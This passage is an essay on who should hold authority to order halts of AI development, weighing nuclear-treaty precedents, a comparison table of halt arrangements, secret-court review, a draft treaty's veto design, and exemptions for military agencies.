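Nuclear weapons offer two precedents for unequal restraint. In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, but would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then allowed five countries to keep their weapons while they pursued disarmament in good faith, and all five still have them. The treaty has probably helped limit the number of nuclear powers, so unequal restraint can be useful, but a temporary exemption can last for generations.

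| Who can order a halt | Speed | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minister | Hours | Elections and later court review | One person can misuse it |
| A minister, then a judge | Hours, with review in days | The judge can end the order | The judge may hear only one side |
| Several independent bodies | Days | Abuse needs several accomplices | A real emergency may not wait |
| Two rival countries, each with a veto | Days or weeks | They distrust each other | They may agree to exempt themselves |
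| An international body without AI of its own | Days or weeks | It gains less from a halt | It relies on its members to enforce the order |

Court approval is a weaker check than it appears. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. In its first three decades or so, it rejected about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications. Defenders say the government often changed its applications after judges objected, but the public couldn't verify this. A court reviewing AI shutdowns should also hear from the company and from an independent technical expert who has seen the evidence.

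MIRI's draft treaty relies on rivalry between the United States and China to prevent abuse. Each would have a veto, so either would struggle to get the council to halt the other's AI while keeping its own. The vetoes would protect other countries much less. If the two agreed to exempt their armed forces, no other country could initially vote against the exemption.

The best arrangement would probably combine several of these, with different rules for different decisions. One official could order a 72-hour halt without waiting for anyone else's agreement, which would be fast enough for many emergencies. Three of five independent bodies would have to agree to extend it, and the official couldn't issue a second order on the same evidence. An exemption should be harder to get than a halt, because the exemption creates the advantage that someone might abuse. It could require agreement from four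 of the five bodies, list the chips it covered, and expire after a few months.

The exemption rule would have to cover military and intelligence agencies, or it would miss the organisations most able to abuse a halt. They would resist, since inspectors might learn about weapons and spying. Inspectors could limit what they learned by checking only how many chips were running and how much power the chips used. This would expose a large secret project without revealing exactly what the chips were doing. The agency that ordered halts should not run frontier AI, even though it would then depend on others for some of its technical expertise.

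A government can ignore any division of authority, but doing so is difficult because many people in different organisations would have to cooperate, including the technicians who would switch off one data centre and leave another running. Governments should therefore be slow to automate those jobs. A fully automatic shutdown would be faster, but nobody would have the chance to refuse an unlawful order.
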